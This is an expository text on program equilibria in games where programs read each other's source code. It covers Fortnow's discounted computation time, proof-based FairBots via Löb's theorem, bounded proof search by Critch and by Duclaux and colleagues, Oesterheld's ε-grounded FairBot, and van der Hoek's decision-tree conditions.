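Fortnow set out the idea in *Discounted Time* (2008), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. It criticises hard time limits because they can count an answer after one hour as a success and an answer after 61 minutes as a failure, although most people would barely notice the difference. Economists treat delay more gradually. They assume that people prefer a dollar today to a dollar next year, and multiply later payoffs by a discount factor. Fortnow applies such a factor to steps of computation, and *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* builds a program game on it.

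### The payoff rules

In this game, each player can submit any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Any ordinary programming language without a memory limit would also work. Each program receives the text of both programs as input. The base game has two players, finitely many actions and no negative payoffs.

The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. If a player's program takes t steps to output an action, the player's payoff is multiplied by δᵗ. The full rules follow, where t is each player's own running time.

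| Which programs halt | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both | δᵗ u₁(a₁, a₂) | δᵗ u₂(a₁, a₂) |
| Only player 1's | δᵗ times the highest payoff that a₁ allows | 0 |
| Only player 2's | 0 | δᵗ times the highest payoff that a₂ allows |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A program that outputs something other than an action counts as one that never halts. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². With that δ, running for a million steps reduces a player's payoff by about a millionth, and running for a trillion steps reduces it by about 63 per cent.

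Each player's payoff shrinks only with their own program's running time. Fortnow says the results would also hold if both running times counted, but prefers not to punish a player for the opponent's slowness. If a program runs its opponent, the opponent's steps still reduce the player's payoff because they count toward the program's own running time.

Fortnow and Santhanam's *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) applies the discount to games in which programs can't read each other, and lets the players have different discount factors. Two players' payoffs might both halve after a second, while one player's computer performs a million operations in that second and the other's performs a trillion. The player with the faster computer then loses far less per operation, so a faster computer has the same effect as more patience.

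The restriction to non-negative payoffs matters because the discount moves every payoff towards 0, so a player who expects a loss would want to delay it. Subtracting 5 from every payoff doesn't affect the players' choices in an ordinary game, but here it would turn the standard Prisoner's Dilemma into a game where every action leads to a loss and the best program would never halt.

### Familiar programs under the discount

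The slow defector now gains nothing by stalling. CopyBot has no deadline, so it runs the defector until it defects, then defects too. The defector gets 1, discounted for the time it spent counting. Two CopyBots still run each other forever and get 0 each, so they are not in equilibrium.

Two CliqueBots can still be in equilibrium. If comparing the two texts takes t steps, each CliqueBot earns 3δᵗ, while a deviator earns at most 1, so neither player gains by deviating as long as 3δᵗ is at least 1. When δ is 1 − 10⁻¹², that allows about 1.1 trillion steps. Submitting a faster version of CliqueBot to save a few steps would not help, because the other player's program would defect against the new text.

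Two copies of K, the program that cooperates with its own text and copies any other opponent, are no longer an equilibrium. They earn 3δᵗ each, where t is again the time for the comparison. If player 1 switches to CooperateBot, player 2's K runs it and cooperates, and player 1 earns slightly more for every δ below 1 because CooperateBot answers at once. Equilibria between FairBots fail for the same reason, since FairBots also cooperate with CooperateBot.

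The discount therefore favours programs that punish every deviation, including a harmless one.

### The folk theorem and the punishing program

Fortnow's folk theorem assumes that, for each player, some outcome of the base game gives that player more than their punishment level. The target payoffs can be any that are feasible with correlation and give each player at least their punishment level. For any such target and any ε > 0, there is a δ < 1 for which some equilibrium gives each player a payoff within ε of their target.

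ε is chosen before δ. Suppose the target payoff is 3 for each player, the programs need a million steps, and ε is 0.001. Discounting must then lower each player's payoff by no more than 0.001, so 1 − δ can be anything up to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The payoffs only come close to the target because the programs take some time to run and because there are more probability distributions over actions than Turing machines to generate them. The equilibrium itself is exact, since neither player can gain anything by deviating.

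Programs in this model are deterministic, but a player may choose at random which program to submit. In the proof, each player writes a random string into the program, and the two strings together select a pair of actions, which is how the players achieve correlation without a common signal. Each program then works as follows:

1. It compares the opponent's text with the expected text, ignoring the random string.
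2. If they match, it plays the action that the two strings select.
3. If they don't match, it runs the opponent's program on the two submitted texts and waits for an action. It then plays whatever gives the opponent the lowest payoff against that action.

A deviator whose program never halts gets 0. A deviator whose program halts gets the worst payoff that its action allows, because the punishing program has already found the action by simulation. This step of the proof requires deterministic programs, because if a deviator's program could toss a coin, the toss in the simulation might come out differently from the toss in the actual game.

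In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the simulation in step 3 is unnecessary because defecting hurts the opponent most whatever the opponent does. The simulation also makes an accidental mismatch worse for both players. Two versions of this program that differ by a space never halt against each other, as with K, so both players get 0 instead of the 1 that mismatched CliqueBots get.

### Which punishment level the proof reaches

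*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* defines the punishment level in a way that doesn't fit its own proof. The printed formula for player 1 is

min over a₂ of max over a₁ of u₂(a₁, a₂).

It contains player 2's payoff function, and the formula for player 2 contains player 1's, so the two have evidently changed places. But correcting this still leaves the order wrong. In that order, the deviator responds to the punisher. In the proof, the deviator's program fixes an action first and the punisher responds to it. The level that the construction reaches for player 1 is

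max over a₁ of min over a₂ of u₁(a₁, a₂).

Here player 1 picks the action with the best worst-case payoff. That payoff is never higher than the level in Tennenholtz's theorem, where the punishers may randomise but can't see the deviator's action. Tennenholtz's level is never higher than the one in Fortnow's definition, where the punisher must commit to a single action in advance. If the definition were corrected only for the swapped payoff functions, Fortnow's theorem would therefore cover fewer payoffs than Tennenholtz's in some games, although the proof supports the stronger result.

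In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, all three levels are 1. They differ in games where a player needs to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, for example, a program that sees the opponent's choice can win every time.

### Payoffs that the discount rules out

The theorem requires that each player could get more than the punishment level, and Fortnow gives a game that shows why.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
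|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 plays D | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 can never get more than 1, and U guarantees 1 whatever player 2 does. (The printed formula would put player 1's punishment level at 4, which confirms that the payoff functions are swapped.)

The players could get payoffs of 1 and 3 if player 2 always played R and player 1 played U two times in three. In Tennenholtz's model, a program equilibrium gives these payoffs, since both players get at least the punishment level of 1.

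In Fortnow's model, player 1 would have to run a program that reads player 2's text before acting, and would receive slightly less than 1 because of the time this takes. Player 1 would do better with a program that outputs U immediately. So in any equilibrium, player 1's program plays U or D immediately, without reading anything.

If player 1 always played D, player 2 would get at most 1, so payoffs near 1 and 3 require player 1 to play U sometimes. But then L is better than R for player 2, because it gives 5 instead of 4 against U and the same against D. Once player 2 always plays L, player 1 gets 0 from D, so player 1 always plays U and the payoffs are 1 and 5. No equilibrium has payoffs close to 1 and 3, even when δ is very close to 1.

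The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such gap, because each player can get more than 1. The players can't achieve the borderline payoffs of 1 and 11/3, since player 1 would save time by defecting at once. But player 2 can cooperate with probability 0.34 instead of 1/3, which gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1.02 before the discount, enough to make up for the running time.

### The largest-integer game

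The discounted model can also produce an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. In the largest-integer game, each player names an integer. The player with the larger integer receives 100 and the other receives 0. If the integers are equal, each player receives 50.

Nash's existence theorem doesn't apply to this game because it has infinitely many actions. Whatever strategy one player uses, even a random one, the other can name an integer large enough to win almost every time. Each player can therefore get almost 100, but both can't do so at once, so the game has no equilibrium. Restricting players to loop-free programs doesn't help, because such a program can output only finitely many numbers and the opponent can name one larger than all of them.

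Fortnow's solution is a program that outputs 1 if the opponent's program has the expected text. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and outputs that program's number plus one. If both players submit it, each gets 50 less a small discount. A deviator whose program outputs a number gets 0, because the other program's number is one larger. A deviator whose program simulates the punishing program to add one to its output also gets 0. The simulation never returns an answer, because each number would have to be larger than the other.

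The equilibrium depends on programs that can simulate each other and on the payoff of 0 for a program that never halts. It would still hold without the discount for running time.

Fortnow and Santhanam isolate the effect of the discount by studying the same game without access to source code. They look for pairs of strategies from which any gain by deviating vanishes as the discount per step of computation shrinks to zero. Such pairs exist, but all of them give both players 0 in the limit, because the players spend so long producing ever larger numbers that the discount wipes out the prize. Programs that can read each other share the prize instead.

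A game may also have no Nash equilibrium when computation is costly. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) develops a general theory of such games and gives conditions that guarantee that one exists.

### A conjecture about chess

Fortnow also discusses chess, with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss, so that losing is better than never finishing. If running time did not reduce payoffs, an equilibrium would require perfect play, which neither people nor computers can manage. With a discount factor δ of 1 − 10⁻¹², a win that took more than about 4.6 trillion steps would be worth less than resigning at once, and searching the whole game tree would take far more steps than that.

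Fortnow suggests that an equilibrium would look more like actual chess programs, which search a few moves ahead, estimate who is winning and stop when further search isn't worth the time. This is a conjecture, since nobody has proved that chess has no fast perfect algorithm. Fortnow also thinks it might be impossible to describe the equilibrium exactly.

Another difficulty is that the model reduces payoffs for running time but not for program length. Chess has finitely many positions, so some Turing machine has the best move for each built into its rules and needs little more time than it takes to read the position. Nobody could build such a machine, but a Nash equilibrium must withstand deviations to any program a player could submit. Fortnow and Santhanam find the same problem in a game where one player has to factor the other's number, since a program with a huge table of factors answers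 quickly. They respond with a weaker kind of equilibrium, which only has to withstand deviations to a fixed program as the payoff lost per step shrinks, and they also consider limiting the size of programs.

### When only one program halts

When only one program halts, its player receives the highest payoff that the chosen action allows. This rule rewards a player for making the opponent's program run forever.

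*prisoners dilemma with visible source code* announced a program tournament on the LessWrong forum. The tournament's sample entry, the tester, is an exploitable program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. Two testers cooperate with each other because a tester cooperates with CooperateBot.

Player 1 can exploit it with a version of the trap program that loops forever if the opponent's text is CooperateBot's and defects against everything else. Player 2's tester never halts, so player 1 gets 4, the highest payoff for a defector, and player 2 gets 0. Fortnow mentions an alternative rule that gives a player the lowest payoff their action allows, and says the results would still hold. Under that rule player 1 would get 1, less than the 3 that two testers get.

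This tester has another weakness, though. A program that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against everything else passes the test and gets 4 under either rule. To isolate the effect of the payoff rule, the tester needs to be harder to fool. Suppose it cooperates with its own text at once, and puts any other opponent through two checks:

1. It runs the opponent against CooperateBot, and defects if the opponent defects.
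2. It runs the opponent on the two submitted texts and copies the resulting action.

The program that cooperates only with CooperateBot now fails the second check and gets 1. The program that loops against CooperateBot keeps the tester from reaching the second check, so it still gets 4 under Fortnow's rule and 1 under the alternative. Under the alternative, a player can now gain only the few steps saved by switching to CooperateBot, as with K.

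Reversing the two checks would protect the tester, because it would then see the defection and stop. Like CopyBot, Fortnow's punishing program is safe because it runs the deviator only on the texts the deviator actually receives. The folk theorem therefore holds under both rules, but programs that test their opponents in hypothetical situations are much more vulnerable under Fortnow's rule.

The tournament used the harsher rule, under which a program that failed to answer within ten seconds earned its player only a cooperator's payoff. The organiser explained that a player should never benefit from failing to halt or from tricking an opponent into it. One commenter still warned against running an opponent on a fake input, because an opponent that detected the fake could loop forever. Under these rules, the player whose program ran the test would lose points, but the opponent's player would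 earn no more than from mutual defection.

The lowest-payoff rule also makes looping an effective threat. If player 2's program loops forever against any unexpected text, a deviator gets the worst payoff for whatever action they choose, as if the program had simulated them and responded. Under Fortnow's rule, a defector would get 4 against the same program. But the lowest-payoff rule penalises a player whose opponent submits a program that loops by mistake, and Fortnow wanted to avoid this.

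## Programs that search for proofs about each other

A program can also learn what its opponent will do by proving it. A proof is a finite text that a computer can check line by line, so a program that finds a proof that its opponent cooperates doesn't have to run the opponent. Two programs that search for proofs about each other therefore avoid the endless chain in which two CopyBots get stuck.

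The proof-based FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Vladimir Slepnev described the idea in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues developed it. Their FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Program texts can be encoded as numbers, so a statement about what a program does can be written as a statement of arithmetic.

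CooperateBot's code makes its cooperation easy to prove, so FairBot cooperates with it. PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It therefore defects against DefectBot. A player who faces FairBot can get at most 3, and only by cooperating.

### Two FairBots and Löb's theorem

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Both cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Most people expect both searches to fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of the question of what the two programs would do, and about 95 per cent predicted defection.

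Write ⊢ P if PA proves the statement P, and □P for the arithmetical statement that a proof of P exists. Löb's theorem is

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

In words, if PA can prove that P is true whenever PA proves P, then PA can prove P. This is surprising because □P → P looks like a harmless expression of trust in PA. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. The claim that the hypothesis is true if PA proves it seems safe, but PA could prove that claim only if it could also prove the hypothesis.

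The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself. Ψ is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then P".

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then PA proves "if Ψ has a proof, then P". PA can also verify the proof of Ψ, so it proves that Ψ has a proof. Together these give a proof of P.
2. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if Ψ has a proof, P is true.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is equivalent to Ψ, and PA can carry out the whole argument. So PA proves Ψ.
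4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by step 2, P follows.

For two FairBots, let A be the statement that player 1's program cooperates and B the statement that player 2's does. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so PA also proves

□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds its proof, both cooperate, and both players get 3. The pair is an equilibrium because no program can get more than 3 against FairBot. The equilibrium isn't strict, since CooperateBot also gets 3 against FairBot.

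The argument uses only the rule each program follows, so it also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages. It rules out mutual defection because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. A program with the opposite rule, which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, defects against its copy.

### Proofs of unlimited length

Barasz and colleagues put no limit on the length of a proof, so their FairBot isn't a program in the usual sense. Against DefectBot, it would search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. A stopping rule can't solve this, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether PA proves it.

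An agent in this model is therefore a formula of arithmetic with one blank. Filling the blank with the number that encodes the opponent's formula gives a statement, and the agent cooperates if the statement is true. Since no computer runs the agents, the model doesn't need a payoff for programs that never halt.

This gives every pair of agents an outcome, though it may be impossible to compute. Barasz and colleagues focus on modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on whether PA, or PA with added consistency axioms, proves certain statements about how the opponent acts towards it and towards simpler agents. When two modal agents meet, their rules form a pair of equations. A fixed-point theorem from provability logic shows that these equations always have a solution and that any two solutions are provably equivalent.

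CopyBot and OppositeBot had no such guarantee, because their two definitions contradict each other. To see how provability removes the contradiction, suppose FairBot meets an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that FairBot cooperates. If A now means that FairBot cooperates and B that the other agent does, the equations are

A ↔ □B and B ↔ not □A.

FairBot defects and the other agent cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the other agent cooperates, which is true but has no proof in PA. The other agent cooperates only if PA doesn't prove that FairBot cooperates, so a proof of the other agent's cooperation would also prove that there is a statement PA doesn't prove. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would prove that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

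Researchers have written a computer program that calculates the outcome when modal agents play each other, even though a computer can't run the agents themselves.

The same theorem of Gödel affects PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to get 4 from CooperateBot, where FairBot gets only 3. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. It looks for the proof of defection in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because its search for a proof fails, and PA+1 can prove that the search fails but PA can't.

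PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, and defects against CooperateBot. If it used PA for both searches, without the one axiom added for one of them, two PrudentBots would defect against each other and get 1 each instead of 3.

The second search is also necessary. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that considers only how its opponent acts towards it can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Once PA proves that both of them cooperate with the agent, the agent can't distinguish them.

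### Searches with a budget

Critch and colleagues limit proofs to k characters. They define two programs:

- DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it.
- CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects against it.

Each program tries every string of up to k characters, so its search always ends and both programs always halt.

The outcome depends on the budget k. With a budget of ten characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because no proof of DefectBot's defection is that short. With a billion characters, it finds a proof, defects and gets 1. Two DupocBots with tiny budgets both defect, because neither finds a proof that the other cooperates.

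Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Here □ₖP means that P has a proof of at most k characters, and p(k) is a statement that mentions k. If the proof system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The proofs grow much more slowly than k because the part that depends on k is mostly the number k written out, which takes about log k characters. The proof that two DupocBots cooperate therefore fits within their budgets when k is above the threshold. The theorem doesn't give the threshold's value.

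Two DupocBots with a large common budget thus cooperate. By the same argument, two CupodBots defect, although CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

Trying every string is also extremely slow. There are more than 10³⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, and at Fortnow's suggested discount rate, checking them all would leave almost none of the payoff. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If DupocBot tries the known proof of cooperation first, two copies of it finish in a fraction of a second. But a programmer can do this only for opponents they expect, so DupocBot would still need a good general method of finding proofs about other opponents.

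### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. If the proof searches are unlimited, this follows from the equations, whose solution is that both searches fail. If they are limited, each search is finite, so its failure always has a proof, and one program might find a short proof that the other's search fails.

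Critch and colleagues explain that the symmetry between the two programs doesn't prove that they take opposite actions. Exchanging cooperation and defection in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code, but it doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker, so a proof about cooperation might be shorter than the corresponding proof about defection. If the programs did take opposite actions, DupocBot would have to be the one that defects, since it never cooperates with a defector.

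Duclaux and colleagues close this gap by choosing a suitable proof system, which they call S. It consists of PA with two new symbols, c_C for cooperation and c_D for defection, and the axiom

(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0).

S also includes this axiom with the two symbols exchanged. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument has four steps.

1. Exchanging c_C and c_D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The axioms of PA don't contain these symbols, and the action axiom turns into its other version.
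2. Exchanging the actions in DupocBot, including in the statement it tries to prove, gives CupodBot.
3. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs take opposite actions.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 2 has a technical difficulty, because a sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by a number, and exchanging two symbols would normally leave that number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore construct names that contain the action symbols, so that exchanging the symbols turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

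When DupocBot plays CupodBot in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the player with DupocBot gets 4 and the player with CupodBot gets 0. Two CupodBots are not an equilibrium, even at large budgets where they get 1 each, because either player can get 4 by switching to DupocBot.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but this doesn't affect the validity of the proofs the kernel accepts. The results rest on ten definitions and an existing library of logic, and a reader still has to check that the definitions are the right ones.

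Much of the code concerns an assumption behind the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues assume that verifying a proof inside the system takes a proof whose length is proportional to the original's. For S, Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

### A program that always defects

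Löb's theorem also refutes the answer to one of Critch and colleagues' worked examples. They define DIMCID, a program that defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection, and cooperates otherwise. In an exercise they mark as easy, they ask how DIMCID plays against CooperateBot, and they answer that both cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every program once its budget is large enough. In logic, "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" is true whenever I don't cooperate, whatever the opponent does. So a short proof that DIMCID defects would also give a proof of the statement DIMCID is looking for, and DIMCID would find it and defect. The claim that DIMCID defects therefore follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it is true. DIMCID gets 4 against CooperateBot, as DefectBot does.

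This also settles another open problem from Critch and colleagues, the outcome of DupocBot against DIMCID. Both programs defect, because DupocBot can't prove that a defector cooperates.

CIMCIC, the cooperative counterpart of DIMCID, doesn't have this flaw. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, so whenever it finds a proof, both programs cooperate. Critch and colleagues show that two CIMCICs cooperate, as do CIMCIC and DupocBot.

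### Results that depend on the length of unknown proofs

Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome for 69 of the 78 pairs in their library of twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question about proof length. One of these nine is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise.

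CupodTrollBot's search fails against DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove within k characters that CupodTrollBot cooperates, so it needs a short proof that a search of k characters fails. Such a proof would show that S has no contradiction of length about k, because a contradiction would let S prove anything. S proves this for every particular k, by a finite check, but nobody knows whether a proof of about k characters exists. If one fits within k characters, both programs cooperate. Otherwise DupocBot defects and gets 4.

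The difficulty comes from how CupodTrollBot runs its test. If it compared the two texts directly, as CliqueBot does, DupocBot would need only a short proof that the texts differ, and both programs would cooperate at large budgets. When proof length is limited, two programs that play identically may therefore be treated differently because one is harder to analyse.

The following table gives DupocBot's results at a common budget k, with the payoff of DupocBot's player first.

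| Opponent | Payoffs | Budgets | What the result rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | Every k | Soundness |
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | Large k | A short proof about a simple program |
| DupocBot | 3, 3 | Large k | Bounded Löb's theorem |
| CupodBot | 4, 0 | Every k | Soundness and the symmetry of S |
| CupodTrollBot | 3, 3 or 4, 0 | Large k | An open question about proof length |

The results against DefectBot, CooperateBot and DupocBot also hold in other sound systems that meet Critch's efficiency conditions, although the thresholds differ. The proof for CupodBot relies on the symmetry of S, so it doesn't automatically carry over to a system that treats the two actions differently.

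It is also uncertain whether a PrudentBot with a budget of k cooperates with its copy. Duclaux and colleagues find that this depends on the same question. The version with unlimited proofs avoids the problem by using PA+1, but they note that with budgets, only a larger budget can help. For example, one can prove that a search fails by listing all strings of up to k characters and checking that none is the proof in question, but the length of this proof grows exponentially with k.

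### FairBots of different kinds

Oesterheld's randomised version of CopyBot is another kind of FairBot, called ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is its probability of cooperating without running the opponent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that proponents of simulation consider it more robust and less "mind-bending" than proof search. The players don't have to agree on this, because Oesterheld proves that the two kinds of FairBot cooperate with each other.

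Let A be the statement that DupocBot cooperates and B the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. DupocBot's rule gives □B → A. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates by chance or copies DupocBot, so A → B whatever the random numbers are. Together, these imply □B → B. By Löb's theorem, B has a proof, DupocBot finds it, and both cooperate.

This argument doesn't depend on the size of ε, so it also works for CopyBot, where ε is 0. CopyBot runs DupocBot, which reads CopyBot's text without running it, so the chain ends after one step. CopyBot therefore cooperates with DupocBot even though it never halts against a copy of itself.

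Oesterheld proves that any two programs chosen from DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot form a cooperative equilibrium under two conditions. One of the conditions is that ε is at most 2/3. A player who defects against the ε-grounded FairBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, so the expected payoff is 1 + 3ε. If ε is above 2/3, this exceeds the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation.

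The second condition concerns PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot by chance, so Oesterheld has PrudentBot accept an opponent that defects with probability at least θ, where θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.95, θ is too high and PrudentBot defects. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates one time in ten, so PrudentBot gets 1.3 and FairBot gets 0.9, instead of 3 each.

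CliqueBot defects against all four programs, since none of them has its text.

Oesterheld's proofs put no limit on proof length or running time. In practice, each time the ε-grounded FairBot runs DupocBot, it has to wait for DupocBot's whole search to finish. Under a time limit, the ε-grounded FairBot might not finish, even if DupocBot does.

### Players with different proof systems or budgets

Two FairBots can also cooperate if they use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues show that it is enough for the systems to share a part that is strong enough for Löb's theorem and can prove that both systems include it. Any proof in the shared part counts for both programs, so the argument for two FairBots works there. The systems may even contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent.

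The false axiom is still a risk to the player who relies on it. An agent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent always defects, since PA is consistent. But the FairBot with the false axiom can prove that this agent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

A consistent system that includes PA can't prove the wrong action for a program that always halts, because a finite computation settles what the program does and PA can verify every step. An inconsistent system would prove that every opponent cooperates, so FairBot would become CooperateBot. If the game allows only halting programs, the proof system therefore only needs to be consistent, while the model with unlimited proofs needs a sound one.

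Critch's bounded theorem assumes that both players use the same proof system. If they used different systems, a proof within the length limit in one might be too long in the other, so the limits would have to be large enough to allow for the difference.

Players who use the same proof system can usually still cooperate if their budgets differ. If player 1 has a budget of k and player 2 has 2k, any proof that player 1's DupocBot can find is also short enough for player 2's to find. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that they cooperate once k is large enough.

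Cooperation can fail when the budgets are very unequal. Suppose player 1's DupocBot has a budget of 1,000 characters and player 2's has a budget so large that the number itself has 2,000 digits. If a statement about player 2's program has to include that number in full, the statement alone exceeds player 1's budget. Player 1's program then finds no proof that player 2's program cooperates, so it defects. Player 2's program can't prove that player 1's program cooperates, so it defects too, and both players get 1.

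Critch avoids this by letting a FairBot search proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of its opponent's text and G is an increasing function fixed in advance. Any two such programs cooperate if both values of k exceed some threshold, however far apart they are. If a proof can be verified by another proof of proportional length, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² grows fast enough. An opponent's text of 2,000 characters then adds 28 million characters to the limit on proof length.

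## Programs that condition on the opponent's action instead of its text

A FairBot responds to what its opponent does, but it first has to find a proof, which may be too long for its budget. Van der Hoek and colleagues avoid this search by defining a language in which a program states a condition on the players' actions, such as "cooperate if and only if the opponent cooperates". Neither program works out what the other will do. The actions must satisfy both programs' conditions, like the unknowns in a pair of equations, so there may be one solution, several or none.

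### Why programs can't simply compare behaviour

Van der Hoek and colleagues distinguish a program's text from its meaning, the function from each pair of program texts to the program's action. A CliqueBot that compared meanings would cooperate with any rewording of itself, but no algorithm can make this comparison for all programs in a general-purpose language, even if they all halt.

For any computation M, we can write a program that runs M for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters, then defects if M has finished and cooperates otherwise. If M never finishes, the program always cooperates, so it has the same meaning as CooperateBot. If M finishes after a million steps, the program defects against every opponent whose text has at least a million characters, so the two differ in meaning. An algorithm that could decide whether any two programs have the same meaning could therefore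 decide whether M ever finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every M.

A player doesn't need the opponent's full program text, because only the opponent's action in the current match affects the payoffs. Van der Hoek and colleagues take their approach from model checking, a technique for testing whether a system with finitely many states has a given property. In their first sketch, a program checks whether the opponent's program cooperates when given the two submitted texts. They expect this check to become very complex in a real programming language, so they replace programs with decision trees.

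### Decision trees and coherent outcomes

A player's tree forks in each round of the game. At each fork, one branch has a condition and the other has its negation, and each leads to an action. The conditions can refer to any player's actions, including the player's own, in past, present or future rounds, but not to the programs' texts.

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the tree has a single fork. The player cooperates if the condition is true and defects if it is false, so the condition fully specifies the program.

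An outcome is coherent if each player's condition justifies that player's action. In the one-shot game, this means that every cooperator's condition is true and every defector's condition is false. One can find the coherent outcomes by checking both players' conditions in each of the four possible outcomes, without considering payoffs. An earlier conference version of the work calls these "stable outcomes", but they need not be equilibria.

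Four conditions depend only on the opponent's action. Two are constant and give CooperateBot and DefectBot. The other two give programs here called Match, which cooperates if and only if the opponent does, and Mismatch, which cooperates if and only if the opponent defects. The table lists the coherent outcomes for each pair of programs, with C for cooperation, D for defection and the row player's action first.

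| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | CC | CD | CC | CD |
| DefectBot | DC | DD | DD | DC |
| Match | CC | DD | CC or DD | none |
| Mismatch | DC | CD | none | CD or DC |

Match is defined to play the same action as its opponent, while CopyBot runs its opponent and copies the result. CopyBot never halts against itself or against OppositeBot, but the table shows that these two failures have different causes. Two copies of Match have more than one solution, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy their definitions. Match and Mismatch have no solution, because their actions would have to be both equal and different.

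Van der Hoek and colleagues describe Match as an encoding of Tennenholtz's program, known here as CliqueBot. However, CliqueBot defects against CooperateBot, while Match cooperates with it. Like CliqueBot, Match never cooperates with a defector in a coherent outcome, but its exact wording doesn't matter. A player could write "cooperate unless the opponent fails to cooperate" and get the same coherent outcomes against every opponent.

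### Conditions on one's own action

A player may also submit the condition "I cooperate if and only if I defect". Neither action satisfies this condition, so no outcome is coherent, whatever the opponent submits. Either action satisfies the condition "I cooperate if and only if I cooperate", so if both players submit it, all four outcomes are coherent.

When self-reference is allowed, a condition amounts to a list of the outcomes its player accepts. It can be true or false in each of the four outcomes independently, so there are sixteen conditions with different meanings. For example, Match accepts CC and DD, and CooperateBot accepts the two outcomes in which its own player cooperates. The coherent outcomes are the ones on both players' lists. To check whether two conditions have the same meaning, we only need to compare them in the four outcomes.

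Van der Hoek and colleagues give a pair of programs with three coherent outcomes. Player 1 cooperates if and only if both players cooperate, and player 2 defects if and only if both defect. Each condition rules out only the outcome in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects.

They also consider the condition "I cooperate if and only if my cooperation implies the opponent's", and write that both CC and DD are coherent outcomes when two players submit it. Under their own definitions, only CC is coherent. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a player who defects makes it true, and the condition then requires that player to cooperate. The condition therefore has no coherent outcome against DefectBot. CIMCIC, which needs a proof of the same implication, avoids this problem because it defects when its proof search fails.

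### When exactly one outcome is coherent

When conditions are circular, there may be several coherent outcomes or none. A decision, meaning one player's choice in one round, depends on the decisions its condition mentions and on whatever those depend on in turn. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that if no decision depends on itself, exactly one outcome is coherent. At least one decision then depends on no others, so its condition is true or false regardless of them. Once it is settled, another can be settled, and so on until every action is fixed.

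Programs that condition only on earlier rounds always have a single coherent outcome. Two players who use tit for tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate in every round. If one of them starts by defecting, they take turns defecting.

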